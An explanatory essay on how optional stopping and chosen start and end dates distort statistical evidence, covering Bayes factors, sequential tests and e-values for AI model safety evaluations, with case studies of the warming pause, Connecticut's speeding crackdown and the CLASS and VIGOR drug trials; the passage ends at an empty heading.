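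De Heide and Grünwald simulated a test of whether a fertilizer changes the height of wheat, using the Cauchy distribution, a popular default prior for the size of the effect. Taken literally, this prior gives a fertilizer a chance of more than one in twenty of adding six metres to plants that normally grow to two. When the true effects came from the prior, the odds were right, as in Rouder's simulations. When the true effect was instead fixed at 0.3 standard deviations, the odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and badly off with optional stopping, where experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence.

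The formula above shows why. Suppose that real effects are always 0.3 standard deviations, and that an experiment reaches 10 to 1 after only four observations. That result is only 2.3 times as probable with the effect as without it, because such a small effect rarely produces such extreme data so soon. If the experiment instead reaches 10 to 1 after 25 observations, the correct ratio is 12 to 1, which is close to the reported one. The discrepancy arises because large effects are common under the prior, and early stopping selects results that look like large effects.

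Optional stopping causes a deeper problem when a default prior depends on the design of the experiment. A common prior for the slope of a regression line, for example, depends on the number and spread of the points along the horizontal axis. If a researcher plans to measure 40 plants but looks at the results after 23, it's unclear whether to use the prior for 23 or for 40. An analyst who fitted an AI trend line with this prior would change the prior with each new model release.

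Other default priors depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for an unknown success rate, takes one form for a fixed number of attempts and another for stopping at the third failure. In the textbook example used to show that Bayesians can ignore the stopping rule, with 9 successes and 3 failures, this prior gives a posterior mean of 0.73 under the first plan and 0.76 under the second.

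De Heide and Grünwald suggest using bets to test whether a prior expresses real belief. Under the fixed-sample version of Jeffreys' prior, it is worth taking a bet that pays 11 cents if the success rate is within one percentage point of 0% or 100%, and loses a dollar if it is between 49% and 51%. They offered this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior, and most declined.

The limit of 1/k on false alarms holds under more conditions than the calibration of the odds. It holds for any proper prior on the effect that is fixed in advance, if the null hypothesis is a single exact value such as θ = ½. De Heide and Grünwald add that it also holds for the standard Bayesian t-test, where the null hypothesis leaves the variance unspecified, because the test uses a special prior for the variance. No such prior exists for comparing two proportions whose common value is unknown, which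 is usually the case when an evaluator compares the failure rates of two AI models on separate sets of prompts.

In simulations with pairs of scientists, optional stopping distorted the data themselves. Scientist A stops when the Bayes factor reaches a set value, for example 10 or 1/10. Scientist B samples from the same population and stops whenever A does, so their samples are the same size, but B's results don't affect the decision. With strict thresholds, A's effect sizes and Bayes factors tended to be higher than B's. With looser ones, A's results fell into two clusters. Bayes' rule worked correctly, but A's sample was unrepresentative. The bias disappeared when A instead stopped once the estimated effect had stabilized.

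A Bayesian can reply that a good prior would lower A's high estimates. That is true on average over the prior, but the simulations held the true effect at fixed values, as de Heide and Grünwald did, and a prior chosen for convenience may lower them by the wrong amount. Andrew Gelman took a middle position in a comment under Mayo's post. He said that the likelihood principle holds for inference within a model but not for checking the model, and that data-dependent stopping makes the inference more sensitive to the model's assumptions.

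### Withheld results change the likelihood

The Bayesian argument that optional stopping doesn't matter assumes that the reader has all the data. The factor s cancels because it depends only on observations that the reader can see. Berger and Wolpert insist that the data include everything relevant, even the timing. In one of their examples, observations arrive about once a second if θ is 0.49 and about once an hour if θ is 0.51, so a reader who learns the 60 results but not how long they took lacks the best evidence about θ.

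In the earlier safety test, the evaluator ran batches of 50 prompts, up to a maximum of five, and stopped at the first batch with no failures. The first three batches had four failures in total and the fourth had none, so the test ended there. Suppose we want to know whether the model fails on 0.5% of prompts or on 2%.

| What the reader has | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The clean batch, taken as the only one | 2.1 to 1 for 0.5% |
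| The clean batch, knowing there were up to five tries | 1.1 to 1 for 0.5% |
| All four batches | 13 to 1 for 2% |

In the last row, the stopping rule is irrelevant. Four failures in 200 prompts have a likelihood proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)¹⁹⁶, where θ is now the failure rate, whether the evaluator planned 200 prompts or stopped at the first clean batch. In the other rows, the reader knows only that a clean batch turned up. The probability of that is (1 − θ)⁵⁰ for a single try and 1 − (1 − (1 − θ)⁵⁰)⁵ for up to five. These are not proportional, so the number of tries allowed matters. With unlimited tries, a clean batch is certain for any failure rate below 100%, so publishing one gives no evidence about which of those rates is correct. A Bayesian who ignores the number of tries allowed is using the wrong likelihood, and the stopping rule principle does not justify doing so.

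Statisticians can put the selection into the likelihood. Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988), in *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, do so for studies that researchers leave unpublished, using a weighted distribution. If a result x has a chance w(x) of publication, the likelihood of a published result is

w(x) f(x | θ) / P(θ)

where P(θ) is the overall chance that a study gets published. The weight w(x) cancels, as s did, but P(θ) does not, because it depends on the unknown θ. Outsiders seldom know w, so Iyengar and Greenhouse suggest trying a range of plausible weights to see how much the conclusion moves. *Nonignorable missing data*, a textbook section on the same problem, likewise calls for modelling the data and the selection process together.

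The same distinction applies to trend charts. Subject to the doubts about priors, the stopping rule principle covers a laboratory that tests new models until its trend line looks steep and then publishes every result, but not one that leaves out the runs, models or years that would have flattened the line. An author who updates a chart only after good results fits both descriptions. Each update may be complete on the day it appears, but between updates readers don't see the disappointing models, so a long silence is weak evidence of a slowdown. Readers can add missing years back to the chart and recompute the slope if the data are public, but they can't do this for runs the laboratory never disclosed.

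## How can evaluators keep looking at results without being misled?

Stricter thresholds can hold the overall false positive rate at 5% despite repeated looks. Statisticians first worked them out for a planned number of looks, and later for looks at any time.

### Planned looks

In a group sequential design, the evaluator collects data in a fixed number of stages and tests everything collected so far after each stage. The thresholds are high enough that, if there is no effect, the chance of crossing at least one is 5%.

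In 1977 Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. In 1979 O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and fall as data accumulate. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) states their rule this way: at look j of K, z must exceed c√(K/j), where c depends on K and the permitted error rate. For five equally spaced looks, c is 2.04.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
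| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 4.56 (p = 0.000005) |
| 2 | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 3.23 (p = 0.001) |
| 3 | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 2.63 (p = 0.009) |
| 4 | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 2.28 (p = 0.023) |
| 5 | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 2.04 (p = 0.041) |

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a simpler rule named after Peto, which requires p below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. Its total error rate is at most 5.4%.

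These thresholds would have helped the evaluator who found a 60 to 40 split after 100 counted prompts and an even split in the next 100. With two planned looks, Pocock's threshold is z = 2.18 at both, and O'Brien and Fleming's is 2.80 at the first and 1.98 at the second. Under either rule, the evaluator would continue after the first 100 prompts, where z = 2.0, and find no significant difference after all 200, where z = 1.4.

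The evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing the data. In the lymphoma trial that Pocock described, z was about 2.1 at the fifth look. With equally spaced looks, that is just above O'Brien and Fleming's threshold but below Pocock's. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a given effect, a five-look Pocock design requires planning for about 21% more data than a single test, while an O'Brien–Fleming design requires about 3% more. But Pocock's design stops sooner when the effect is large.

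Both designs assume a fixed schedule, which is hard to keep in practice. In 1983 Lan and DeMets proposed alpha spending, which treats the 5% as a budget. A function f(t) sets how much of the budget the evaluator may have used once a share t of the planned data is in. *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers* (2025) gives the two standard functions, which for a 5% budget are

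Pocock type: f(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: f(t) = 2Φ(−1.96/√t)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When a quarter of the data is in, the first function allows a 1.8% chance of a false positive, and the second allows only 0.009%. To be significant at a first look then, a result must reach z = 2.37 under the first function or z = 3.92 under the second.

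The choice of threshold can decide whether a trial stops. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after a stroke, which stopped after 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up. The result corresponds to a z of about 2.9, which crosses the Pocock-type threshold but not the O'Brien–Fleming type. The estimated benefit held up when the investigators added the 47 other patients already enrolled, but 47 patients are too few for a strong check.

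With alpha spending, evaluators don't have to space their looks evenly or know in advance how many they will take. They must still fix the spending function and the planned total beforehand, and adding a look because the last one was promising breaks the guarantee. They can always stop a comparison that looks hopeless. Ciolino and colleagues point out that this does not raise the false positive rate, though it makes missing a real effect more likely.

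When no formula fits, analysts can find thresholds by simulation, which *Confidence Horizons* (2026) mentions as an option for group sequential tests. For example, an analyst who plans to refit a trend line after each of the next five model releases could simulate thousands of series with a constant slope and raise the threshold until only 5% of them show a "significant" acceleration at any of the five refits.

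### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test that needs no schedule. After every observation, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio of the second of two specific hypotheses to the first. Let α be the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing the second hypothesis and β the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing the first. The evaluator stops and accepts the second if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, stops and accepts the first if it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise continues.

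*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, uses this method to check whether an update has made an agent worse. Suppose the agent used to succeed in 90% of runs and a drop to 80% would matter, with α set at 5% and β at 10%. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, and each failure doubles it. The evaluator reports a drop if the ratio reaches 18 and reports no drop if it falls to 0.105.

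A test of fixed size with these error rates needs 109 runs. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for the sequential test, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. (*AgentAssay* gives 34 for the 80% case, but its own formula yields 54.) If the true rate is 85%, the average rises to about 80 runs, and an unlucky series can take well over 109. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average when the true rate is 90% or 80%.

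### E-values and Ville's inequality

Wald's test sets a rule for when to stop, but in practice evaluations also stop for other reasons. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing models that read financial charts, lists budget limits, interim results and providers withdrawing a model. E-values remain valid whatever the reason for stopping.

An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value's expected value is at most 1. A running e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each result before it arrives, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. No betting strategy makes money on average if the hypothesis is true, so a gambler who has turned £1 into £20 has evidence that the hypothesis is false.

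Ville's inequality makes this exact. Let E₀ = 1, let Eₙ never be negative, and suppose that under the hypothesis the expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than the current one. Then

P(Eₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

For α = 5%, 1/α is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the gambler leaves on reaching £20, which happens with probability p. Leaving early cannot turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the gambler's average holding is still at most £1. The cases that reach £20 contribute at least 20p to that average, so 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%. This argument doesn't depend on the number of looks, so an evaluator who rejects the hypothesis when the running e-value reaches 20 can check after every prompt.

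### A safety test that can stop at any time

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model fails on fewer than 2% of prompts of some kind, which means rejecting the hypothesis that the failure rate is 2% or more. The evaluator expects the true rate to be near 0.5% and bets on that rate. The e-value starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.995/0.98, about 1.0153, because a pass is slightly more probable at a failure rate of 0.5% than at 2%. Each failure multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25.

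If the true rate is exactly 2%, the expected multiplier is

0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1

so the bet is fair. At a higher rate, failures are more common and the expected multiplier is below 1. At 5%, for example, it is 0.977. Ville's inequality therefore covers every rate from 2% upwards, and the chance of wrongly clearing the model is at most 5% for all of them.

With no failures, the e-value reaches 20 after 198 prompts, because 1.0153¹⁹⁷ is just below 20 and 1.0153¹⁹⁸ is just above. Each failure takes 92 passes to offset. A fixed-size test needs only 149 clean prompts, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%, so being able to stop at any time requires about a third more prompts here.

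| Failures | Prompts until the e-value reaches 20 | Fixed-size test that allows this many failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 198 | 149 |
| 1 | 290 | 236 |
| 2 | 382 | 313 |

The fixed-size tests need fewer prompts in every row, but the evaluator has to pick a row in advance. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes the 149-prompt test only 47% of the time. If it fails once, the evaluator can't extend the test to 236 prompts, because that would give the model a second chance to pass. With the e-value, the evaluator can continue after a failure, and a model with a 0.5% failure rate will eventually reach an e-value of 20, after about 370 prompts on average.

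The bet works less well when the true rate is far from the one the evaluator expected. At a true rate of 1%, the e-value grows so slowly that it takes about 2,550 prompts on average to reach 20. Above roughly 1.1%, the e-value tends to shrink, so the test will usually fail to clear a model with a rate of, for example, 1.5%, even though that is below the limit. An evaluator who is unsure what rate to expect can split the initial £1 among several bets, because an average of e-values is also an e-value.

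Rarer failures need far more prompts under any method. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a fixed-size test needs 299 prompts with no failures to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. The largest of the eight test suites it reviews has 2,100 prompts. An e-value that bets on a true rate of 0.025% would need about 4,000 to rule out 0.1%.

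### Ranges that stay valid

An evaluator may want a range for the failure rate rather than a decision about a single limit. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the sample size was planned in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that all of them include the true value, so it stays valid even if the evaluator stops when an interval looks favorable.

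*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds confidence sequences from e-values. The method tests each possible value of the model's score with its own e-value and keeps the values whose e-value is still below 20. By Ville's inequality, the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever being excluded.

The four batches from the earlier safety test had a total of 4 failures in 200 prompts. A simple e-value against a candidate failure rate is the probability of the data averaged over all rates from 0% to 100%, divided by their probability at the candidate rate. Keeping the rates with e-values below 20 gives a range from 0.15% to 7.9%. This is wider than the ordinary interval, which runs from 0.5% to 5.0% but is valid only if the evaluator had planned on 200 prompts.

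The observed rate at stopping can still be biased, as in the medical trials that ended early, but a confidence sequence is wide enough to include the true rate despite this bias.

### Sequential tests of language models

Several groups applied these methods to AI evaluation in 2026, mainly to save money. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used a Pocock-type design on stored results for 206 models that process images and text. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took a fifth of the benchmark's approximately 14,400 examples.

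They also compared 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models, stopping each comparison when the difference became significant. For pairs more than 2 points apart, this usually saved at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full benchmark, and about 24% of all pairs remained indistinguishable even then. A fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for the sequential test, but the sequential test could use up to twelve times as many examples on a close pair. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for testing many pairs, so the 5% error rate applies to each comparison, not to a whole ranking.

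Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do make that correction in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. They use e-values to limit to 5% the chance that a leaderboard ever falsely claims that one model beats another, however often someone updates it. They ran ten open models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20, each time because closely matched models had swapped places. The e-value method identified the better model in 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, while the next-best valid method needed six. Even after all 20 runs, the e-value method could not rank three of the models relative to one another.

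The UK AI Security Institute's tool, optstop, relies on the Bayesian argument that the stopping rule does not matter. It stops when the 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is less than 5 percentage points wide (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine test settings of about 2,000 planned trials each, stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and the resulting scores differed from scores from the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average.

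Stopping when an estimate is precise is much less dangerous than stopping when it is favourable. But the two can coincide when the failure rate is near zero, because a run with no failures so far looks both precise and safe. To guard against a similar problem with rare successes in capability tests, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the measured rate is below 1%. An evaluator who counts failures needs the same caution. The tool also lacks the error guarantee of a confidence sequence. In one set of simulations, nominal 94% intervals included the true value only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to limited sample sizes.

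E-values also allow an evaluator to choose the next question based on earlier answers. Hsu and Shekhar tried to speed up their confidence sequences by using older models' results to pick the most informative questions, but random selection often worked about as well. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor to search for a model's weaknesses. They tested it on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the e-value kept the risk of a false alarm at 5%. Across their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Because a weak auditor will pass almost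 any model, passing shows only that this particular auditor did not find enough evidence of a problem.

The large savings come from easy comparisons, where one model is clearly better. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, likewise notes that comparing models with similar performance may require almost the full benchmark. Frontier models released within weeks of each other often perform similarly, so evaluators should expect to save less on the comparisons that attract the most attention.

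### Where the guarantees fail

The safety test's calculation assumes that, whatever has happened so far, the next prompt still has at least a 2% chance of failure if the hypothesis is true. Related prompts break this assumption. Suppose the prompts come in groups of ten rewordings, and the model either passes or fails a whole group. Twenty clean groups are enough to push the e-value past 20. But a model that fails 2% of groups will pass twenty in a row 67% of the time, so the test wrongly clears it at least two times in three instead of one in twenty.

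The remedy is to treat each group as a single observation, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* does with related chart questions, but evaluators must first know which results are related. Gao and colleagues warn that evaluators can't check independence from the table of scores alone, and that different random seeds don't ensure it if runs share a cache or a grader's quirks. They advise evaluators who are in doubt to treat each complete run of the benchmark as one observation, which is safe but slow. Evaluators should also shuffle the prompts, because if the easy ones come first, the e-value can reach 20 before the hard ones arrive.

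The model may also change during the test. Suppose a model passes 150 prompts, which brings the e-value to 9.8, and the provider then replaces it without notice with a version that fails 5% of the time. The new version needs only 48 more passes in a row to bring the e-value to 20, and it has a 9% chance of getting them. If the test had restarted with the new version, it would have needed 198 passes in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 26,000. Reaching 20 rejects only the claim that the failure rate was at least 2% throughout the test, which is little evidence about the version now in use. An evaluator should fix the model version where possible and reset the e-value to 1 when the version changes.

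Going back to 1 for any other reason is cheating. The four batches above give an e-value of 0.08 if the evaluator counts them all, but 2.1 if they start over with the clean one. Each new series is another chance to reach 20 by luck. If the evaluator runs ten series and reports them all, readers can average the e-values. One e-value of 20 and nine near zero average about 2, which is weak evidence. If the evaluator reports only one series, readers can't detect the other nine by analyzing it. Registering each series before it starts would help.

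Even in medicine, where these designs are standard, disclosure is incomplete. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, a review of published group sequential trials, found that 24 of 68 did not disclose their stopping rules or boundaries, so readers could not tell which threshold a result had to meet.

*Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2024) proposes a stricter general threshold for readers in that position. It models researchers who p-hack, and who adjust their p-hacking when the threshold changes, to find the threshold that keeps false positives at the intended rate. With the model calibrated to medical science, this means dividing the significance level by five. A result would need p below 0.01 instead of 0.05, or z above 2.58 instead of 1.96. Pocock's design requires about the same threshold at each of ten looks.

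That is a reasonable first discount for a result with an unknown history, but it may be too small for AI. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who combined four questionable practices, and found far too many false positives even at the 0.01 level. The factor of five also reflects conditions in medicine, where another attempt costs much more than another run of a language model test.

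## How much can the choice of start and end date change a trend?

An author who publishes every data point still has to decide where the trend line starts and ends. This choice matters little in a long series but can halve or double the measured rate in a short one, because the chance error in a slope grows quickly as the window shrinks.

### Why short windows are noisy

Suppose a series has n equally spaced points, each of which is a steady trend plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The least-squares slope is

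slope = Σ(t − t̄)y / Σ(t − t̄)²

where y is the measured value at time t and t̄ is the midpoint of the window. The variances of independent errors add up, so the variance of the slope is σ² divided by Σ(t − t̄)². If the points are one step apart, that sum equals n(n² − 1)/12. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of its chance error, is therefore

σ√(12 / (n(n² − 1))) per step

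The standard error of the slope is 0.029σ for 24 points and 0.239σ for 6 points, about eight times as much. Cutting the data to a quarter would only double the error of an average. The slope's error grows more because the remaining points also cover less time, so the same noise tilts the line further. Halving the window from 24 points to 12 makes the slope nearly three times as noisy, while dropping every second point from the full window makes it only about 40% noisier. An evaluator therefore gains more from a longer window than from testing extra models within a short one.

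For an invented AI example, suppose that a developer releases a model every three months and that time horizons really do double every six months. Single models scatter around the trend by 0.75 doublings, a factor of about 1.7, which is roughly the scatter in the earlier series of seven models. The fitted doubling time would then fall within these ranges 95% of the time:

| Models in the line | Standard error of the slope | Fitted doubling time |
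| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.239σ | 3.5 to 20 months |
| 12 | 0.084σ | 4.8 to 8.0 months |
| 24 | 0.029σ | 5.5 to 6.6 months |

With six models, an analyst could find a doubling time of four months or of ten, even though the true rate never changed. The formula also assumes that neighbouring points have unrelated errors. If several points in a row tend to err in the same direction, the real error is usually larger than the formula gives.

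### Many windows to choose from

These ranges assume that the analyst picked the window without looking at the data. Suppose the analyst splits the 24 models into four separate windows of six and tests, at the 5% level, whether the slope in each differs from the known long-run rate. If the rate never changed, the chance that at least one test falsely finds a change is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. An analyst who skips the tests and reports the steepest of the four windows will, on average, report a slope 1.03 standard errors too high. In the example, an error of that size turns a doubling time of six months into 4.4 months.

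Analysts rarely use only windows that don't overlap. The 24 models contain 19 windows of six consecutive models, and 190 windows of six or more. Overlapping windows share data, so multiplying their probabilities no longer works. The slopes of two six-model windows that start one step apart have a correlation of 0.5. If the windows start four steps apart, the correlation is −0.43, because the two models they share are at the end of the first window and the start of the second. An unusually good model in that overlap steepens the first trend line and flattens the second.

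The chance of at least one false change across the 19 windows must therefore lie between 18.5% (for four separate windows) and 62% (for 19 independent tests). Analysts estimate the actual value by simulating many series with a constant trend and calculating the share that contain a window at least as extreme as the one in question.

### The warming pause

Climate scientists have used such simulations to settle a dispute over whether global warming had paused. From about 2009, papers described a "pause" or "hiatus", often dated from 1998, an exceptionally hot year. *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context* (Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2018) found 90 papers that gave enough detail to reconstruct the claimed pause. The start years ranged from 1995 to 2004 and the durations from about 10 to 20 years, usually with little or no statistical reason for the choice. Trends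 shorter than about ten years were so noisy that they could go up or down.

*Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) tested one version of the claim, that warming slowed from 2001 to 2014. In the British temperature record HadCRUT4, temperatures rose by 0.0172 °C a year from 1972 to 2000, with a scatter of 0.103 °C around the trend line, and by 0.0030 °C a year from 2001 to 2014. The formula gives a standard error of 0.0068 °C a year for 14 points, so the later trend was 2.1 standard errors below the earlier one. If the underlying rate had not changed, the probability of a trend that low in a single window chosen at random would be under 2%.

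But nobody had chosen the window at random. Rahmstorf and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial series for 1972 to 2014, all with constant warming and the same scatter, and 31% of them contained at least one 14-year window with a trend as low as the observed one. Treating the 43 years as three separate windows would have given about 6%, and treating all 30 possible windows as independent about 43%, so neither shortcut gives a good estimate. For NASA's record, GISTEMP, the probability of a trend as low as the observed one was under 10% in a single random window, but 73% in at least one of all possible windows. For another claimed slowdown in that record, from 2000 to 2012, the second probability was 96%.

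Rahmstorf and colleagues point out that even these figures are too favourable to the slowdown, because the simulation fixed the window at 14 years, a length that someone had also chosen after seeing the data.

Fyfe and colleagues argued in 2016 that warming from 2001 to 2014 was significantly slower than from 1972 to 2000. A 2017 review by Medhaug and colleagues concluded that whether warming had slowed depends on the period, the dataset and the hypothesis. Risbey and colleagues responded by testing the full range of claimed pauses, using the versions of the data available at the time. In the older HadCRUT data, a few windows had a probability of only 4% or 5%, but neighbouring windows looked ordinary, and the other datasets gave even less support for a slowdown.

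Risbey and colleagues also found that much of the apparent pause came from drawing a separate trend line from 1998. Such a line need not start where the earlier one ended, so it can begin with a jump and then stay flat. In HadCRUT3, an older version of the British record, separate lines from 1998 to any year between 2008 and 2012 were almost flat. When the new line had to start where the earlier one ended, the trend never fell below 0.1 °C per decade in any dataset.

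Temperatures did rise relatively slowly in the 2000s. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre agreed, but called the slowdown unexceptional given the short-term noise. Rahmstorf and colleagues grant that the noise could hide a small change in the trend. They applied the same standard to the opposite claim, that the record heat of 2014, 2015 and 2016 showed an acceleration, and found no statistical evidence for it. The slowdown still drew more attention than the most unusual 15-year trend since 1970, the fast warming from 1992 to 2006, which few papers discussed.

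### Starting at an extreme

The points at the ends of a window affect its slope the most, because each point's weight grows with its distance from the midpoint. In a six-point window, the first point counts five times as much as either of the two middle ones. If the first model in the invented AI example lies two standard deviations above the trend, the expected doubling time rises from 6 months to 10.5 over six models, but only to 6.2 over 24.

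A series that starts at a peak also tends to fall immediately afterwards, an effect called regression to the mean. A record value is usually partly due to luck, and the effect of luck on the next value is zero on average. In a series of independent years with no trend, the highest of five years is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the long-run mean, so the year after it is on average lower by the same amount. If the series has a trend, values fall back towards the trend line instead.

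This makes it hard to judge policies, since governments often act after an especially bad year. In 1955, 324 people died on the roads of Connecticut, the most in any year of the decade so far. That December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that everyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days. In 1956, 284 people died, and Ribicoff credited the programme with saving 40 lives, a reduction of 12.3%.

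In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), Campbell and Ross argued that the high number of traffic deaths in 1955 had probably caused the crackdown, so deaths were likely to fall with or without it. Their plot of 1951 to 1959 shows that the 1956 fall was less than half the size of the previous year's rise, and only slightly larger than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958. Relative to population, deaths fell more in neighbouring Rhode Island, one of their comparison states. Even without regression to the mean, the fall would be weak evidence that the crackdown worked, because a drop from 324 deaths to 284 is only 1.6 standard errors if deaths are independent chance events.

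The 1956 progress reports show how much the end date mattered too. At the end of June, deaths were down by 22, or 15%, and Ribicoff announced that the state had saved lives. By the start of September, the total was 194, compared with 195 a year earlier. Officials then defended the programme with other comparisons, for example that deaths were rising nationally and people were driving more.

The longer series also contained the best evidence for the crackdown, while the comparison of 1955 with 1956 that made the programme famous was the weakest. Deaths in Connecticut kept falling every year until 1959, and the gap between its death rate and those of four neighbouring states kept widening. Regression to the mean could explain one return to normal, but not three further years of improvement. The statistician Gene Glass compared Connecticut's change with those in the other states and got a one-sided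 p-value between 0.05 and 0.07, although simpler tests found nothing close to significance. Campbell and Ross concluded that deaths had fallen steadily but that nobody could clearly prove the crackdown was the reason.

### Ending early in two drug trials

In September 2000, Silverstein, Faich and colleagues reported the CLASS trial in *Gastrointestinal Toxicity With Celecoxib vs Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs*. Celecoxib was a new arthritis drug that its makers hoped would harm the stomach less than older painkillers. Half of the roughly 8,000 patients took celecoxib, and the rest took ibuprofen or diclofenac. The paper covered the first six months, when 11 patients on celecoxib and 20 on the older drugs had a serious ulcer complication, such as bleeding (p = 0.09). Adding ulcers that caused symptoms but no complications raised the totals to 30 and 49 (p = 0.02), and Silverstein and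 colleagues based their conclusion on this combined measure.

Some patients had stayed in the trial for much longer than six months. Witter (2000) examined the full results for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Medical Officer Review*. The middle row of the table below is the difference between the other two rows.

| Period | Ulcer complications, celecoxib | Ulcer complications, older drugs | p-value |
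| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First six months | 11 | 20 | 0.092 |
| After six months | 6 | 1 | – |
| Whole study | 17 | 21 | 0.450 |

Per year of treatment, patients on celecoxib had 47% fewer complications in the first six months but only 23% fewer over the whole study.

The published paper departed from the plan in other ways. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002) report in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* that CLASS was really two trials, with follow-up of up to 12 and 15 months. The plan made ulcer complications alone the main outcome, and it allowed the researchers to claim a difference only if celecoxib beat the older drugs both together and one by one. Jüni and colleagues add that the longer results were available when the researchers submitted the paper, which did not mention them. The publisher sold about 30,000 reprints of the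 paper, and 169 articles had cited it by the time of the critique.

According to Witter, the company that ran the trial gave two reasons for looking at six months separately. It said that six months was a clinically meaningful period that allowed comparison with an earlier trial, and that high-risk patients had dropped out of the groups on older drugs, which would make those drugs look too safe in later comparisons. The second reason has some support, because 9.6% of diclofenac patients left with moderate or severe stomach and bowel symptoms, against 7.5% on celecoxib. But the figure for ibuprofen was also 7.5%, and ibuprofen patients had 11 complications in the first six months and none afterwards, though more of them did leave the trial overall. Witter found no consistent pattern of high-risk patients leaving the older drugs. Even a good reason for preferring six months would not have justified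 leaving out the later results.

Using only the later months would be just as selective. If the drugs were equally risky, seven complications would split at least six to one against celecoxib about 7.5% of the time. *Older people should NOT be prescribed 'coxibs' in place of conventional NSAIDs* (Jüni and Dieppe, 2004) gives relative risks at 12 months of 1.10 against diclofenac and 0.54 against ibuprofen. Both 95% intervals (0.47 to 2.58 and 0.20 to 1.47) include half the risk as well as a higher risk. CLASS did not establish whether celecoxib causes fewer or more ulcer complications.

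The VIGOR trial, published two months after CLASS, compared a similar drug, rofecoxib (Vioxx), with the older drug naproxen. Its data on heart attacks ended on 10 February 2000, before patients had finished treatment. Three more heart attacks followed, all in patients on rofecoxib, and the paper left them out. In 2005 the editors of the journal that had published it, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, set out both counts:

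| Heart attacks | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to the cut-off | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| Including the later three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |

The relative risk was already above four with the early cut-off, so the cut-off did not hide the danger. It had more effect on the results for patients who had no medical need for aspirin, who were the large majority. All three omitted patients belonged to this group, and adding them raised its relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00. Curfman and colleagues objected that the omission had led to the misleading conclusion that the risk differed between patients who needed aspirin and those who did not.

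Merck, which made rofecoxib, replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance, the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported. The paper's lead author, Claire Bombardier, made the same defence in HealthDay's *Vioxx Drama Echoes Earlier Concerns About Missing Data* and noted that the later events had been public since February 2001. The clinical investigator Schnitzer told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that an independent safety board had set the date during the trial.

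If that is right, nobody chose the date to exclude these three patients. But Curfman and colleagues cite a memo showing that at least two of the authors knew of the three heart attacks by 5 July 2000, two weeks before they submitted a first revision and four and a half months before publication. Authors who fix a cut-off date in advance for the main analysis can still report what happened afterwards, which in this case would have taken one added sentence.

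### When a short window is right

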